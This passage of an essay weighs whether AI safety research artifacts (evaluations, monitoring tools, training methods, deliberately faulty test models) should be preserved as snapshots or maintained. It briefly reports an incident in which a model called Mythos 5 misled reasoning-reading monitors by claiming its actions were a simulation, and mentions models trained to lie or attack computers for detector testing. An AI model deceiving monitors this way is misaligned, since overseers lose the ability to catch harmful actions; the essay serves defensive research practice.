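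This works only if the description is good enough. *CODE beyond FAIR* (Di Cosmo, Granger and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI paper that the journal *Nature* published without its code. Other researchers objected that the paper lost much of its scientific value without the code and more detail about the methods, and the journal changed its policy. Volunteers who port tests to Inspect Evals have had similar trouble with unpublished settings.

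Benureau and Rougier's random walk is an even better answer to Drummond, because nobody could have explained why the rewrite gave a different result without the original code. Drummond is right that exact repetition proves little when it succeeds, but it is most valuable when someone else has tried and failed to replicate the finding.

Safety research also includes events that nobody can repeat independently. An outside group can write its own probe, but it cannot train another Mythos 5, and it should not recreate the attack on real companies. The argument for choosing neither goal is therefore strongest for simple methods that many groups can test on models they can download.

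### Choosing what to keep alive

In *Asymptotics of Reproducibility* (2020), the statistician Roger Peng offers a compromise between these positions. He compares choosing software to choosing between wood and concrete for a house. Some materials last longer, but every house deteriorates if nobody maintains it. One of the first groups to promote reproducible research distributed its work on CD-ROMs in the early 1990s, a sensible choice at the time. Peng no longer owns a drive that can read them, and the discs have probably decayed.

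Peng's comparison applies to both snapshots and maintained software, but it gives too little weight to the rate of decay. A snapshot that needs a week of repairs after ten years is much more worthwhile than one that needs a week of repairs every year.

Grants rarely cover upkeep, and its cost grows with every paper a researcher publishes. Peng concludes that some published research will always lack support, so researchers should choose deliberately what to support. Large studies that nobody can easily repeat and studies that collected unique data deserve support most. Researchers can probably stop supporting a small study from ten years ago that others have replicated many times. They could also promise support for a fixed period, such as five years, and then stop unless they find more money.

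Di Cosmo and colleagues suggest an order for the work. Their plan has four tiers of four recommendations each. The last column is an inference, because they do not divide the tiers this way.

| Tier | What researchers do | Which goal it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Publish and archive the code, add a licence, name the authors | Both, but archiving mainly serves snapshots |
| Document | Use clear names, write comments, give examples, describe the functions | Both |
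| Execute | List dependencies, supply an environment, add tests with known results, show real uses | Mainly snapshots, though tests help maintainers too |
| Collaborate | Answer problem reports, explain how to contribute, state the limits of support, build a community | Maintenance |

They want all researchers to share their code and archive it permanently, even code the researchers think isn't worth sharing, before anyone asks for more. They distinguish tools that should grow and last from code that illustrates a single idea, and consider both important. Archiving first is sensible for an ordinary paper, because it takes little effort and nobody can predict which code will matter.

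Their plan makes supplying a container image or a Guix recipe optional, since many researchers lack the expertise to make one. That is too lenient for results that companies or governments use to decide whether a model is safe. These organisations can afford to hire someone who knows how to build a container.

One of the easiest recommendations to follow, from the last tier, is that authors state what support they are willing to give, even if it is none. A sentence in the probe's instructions such as "we will not update this for new models" would let the safety team plan its own port from the start.

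### Five types of safety work

The priorities below depend on two questions about each type of safety work. The first, drawn from Peng's advice to protect what nobody can easily replace, is whether anyone could recreate the record if it disappeared. The second, drawn from TASTE and SecureBio's tests, is whether people will need to use the method on models that do not exist yet. The priorities are inferences from these cases, not an established standard.

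| Type of work | Which goal comes first | The least that somebody should save |
|---|---|---|
| A result cited in a safety decision | Snapshot | The exact model version and safeguards, prompts, settings, test program, full responses and scoring code |
| An evaluation run on each new model | Maintenance | The questions, answer key and test program for every version, with each model's responses |
| An interpretability or monitoring tool | Maintenance | The version behind each published claim, its outputs on fixed inputs, and transcripts of known failures |
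| A training method | Snapshot | The training data, settings and code, and the model's weights before and after training |
| A model trained to show a fault | Snapshot | The weights, the training data and a test that brings out the fault |

When a company cites a result to justify releasing a model, anyone who challenges the decision years later needs to know exactly what was tested. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one set of weights but had different safeguards, and it received updated variants during the work. The statement "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was true of only some of them. Only the developer can save the model itself, while an outside tester can save the variant's name and responses.

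Early versions of a model are the easiest to lose. Anthropic has promised to preserve models it has released or used significantly inside the company, but it isn't clear that this includes every version from partway through training. The fourth incident in Anthropic's investigation involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer should therefore keep any version that supported a decision or caused an incident.

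If the company had to make the same decision about every new model, keeping the evaluation working would matter more than preserving the old result, which would serve mainly as a baseline. Some records, such as detailed answers about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. The company should still keep them, but in an archive that only approved investigators can open.

An evaluation for new models has to work within days, as SecureBio's did, so maintenance matters more. The maintainers should archive a copy whenever they change something that could affect scores. ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra are a good reason to include the program that runs the test in that copy.

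It makes sense to stop maintaining an evaluation when it no longer distinguishes between models, for example because they all get nearly full marks or because the answers have leaked into training data. TASTE has a different problem, which is its small size. Measuring a model's score to within 3 points either way would take about 1,000 pairs, and TASTE has 92. Its developers could add pairs but report the original 92 separately, so that the old scores stay usable. They may eventually need new judgments too, since researchers' views on which proposals are promising will change as the field develops.

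TASTE is available to researchers who fill out a form. This may help keep the answers out of training data, but access then depends on somebody continuing to reply. Di Cosmo and colleagues advise against distributing software on request and cite two studies in which most such requests failed. A copy in an archive with restricted access would be safer because it would not depend on the developers staying in their jobs.

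For a monitoring tool, maintenance matters more, because a tool that cannot read the current model cannot monitor it. The old version is still useful for testing a port, and so are transcripts of real failures. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the transcripts from the incidents. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify its actions as harmless. Without the stored transcript, the developers might not have discovered this weakness until the next incident.

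A snapshot matters more once somebody uses the tool to support a claim about a particular model. One tool Anthropic used to study Mythos 5 describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions can include made-up details. If a better tool later gives a different reading, researchers will want to run both on the same activations. If only one team uses a tool, though, porting it every year may be less work for that team than maintaining a version for everybody.

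Drummond's argument is most convincing for training methods. A company that adopts another group's method will usually rewrite it to fit its own training software, so a maintained version would help few people. But repeating a large training run to check the original claim may cost too much. Saving the weights from before and after training lets others check it for less money. For example, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anyone with both versions of that model could repeat the test, or try another one, without training anything. For a model the size of the probe's, the two sets of weights would take up 28 gigabytes.

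This would not show that the method works on other models. Someone would have to train those models to find out. If many groups start using the same training library, maintenance becomes more valuable because one repair helps them all. If the original experiment's model is small enough for anyone to retrain in an hour, the data and settings matter more than the weights.

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to have a fault, to check whether their methods detect it. For example, a probe's developers might train a model to lie about one subject and see whether the probe detects the lies. Such a model is a test object, so it should stay the same. A replacement trained on the same data may have a weaker fault, or one that appears in other situations, and then a method's new score would not be comparable with its old one.

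A model deliberately trained to have a fault will become less relevant as AI changes. A tool that detects crude lying in a 2023 model may miss subtler lying in a 2026 model. At that point, researchers should train the same kind of fault into a newer model and keep the old one for comparison. Models with dangerous faults, such as a readiness to attack other computers, should not be posted publicly. Their developers can instead publish a hash of the weights and give access to approved researchers, who can then confirm that they are all testing the same model.
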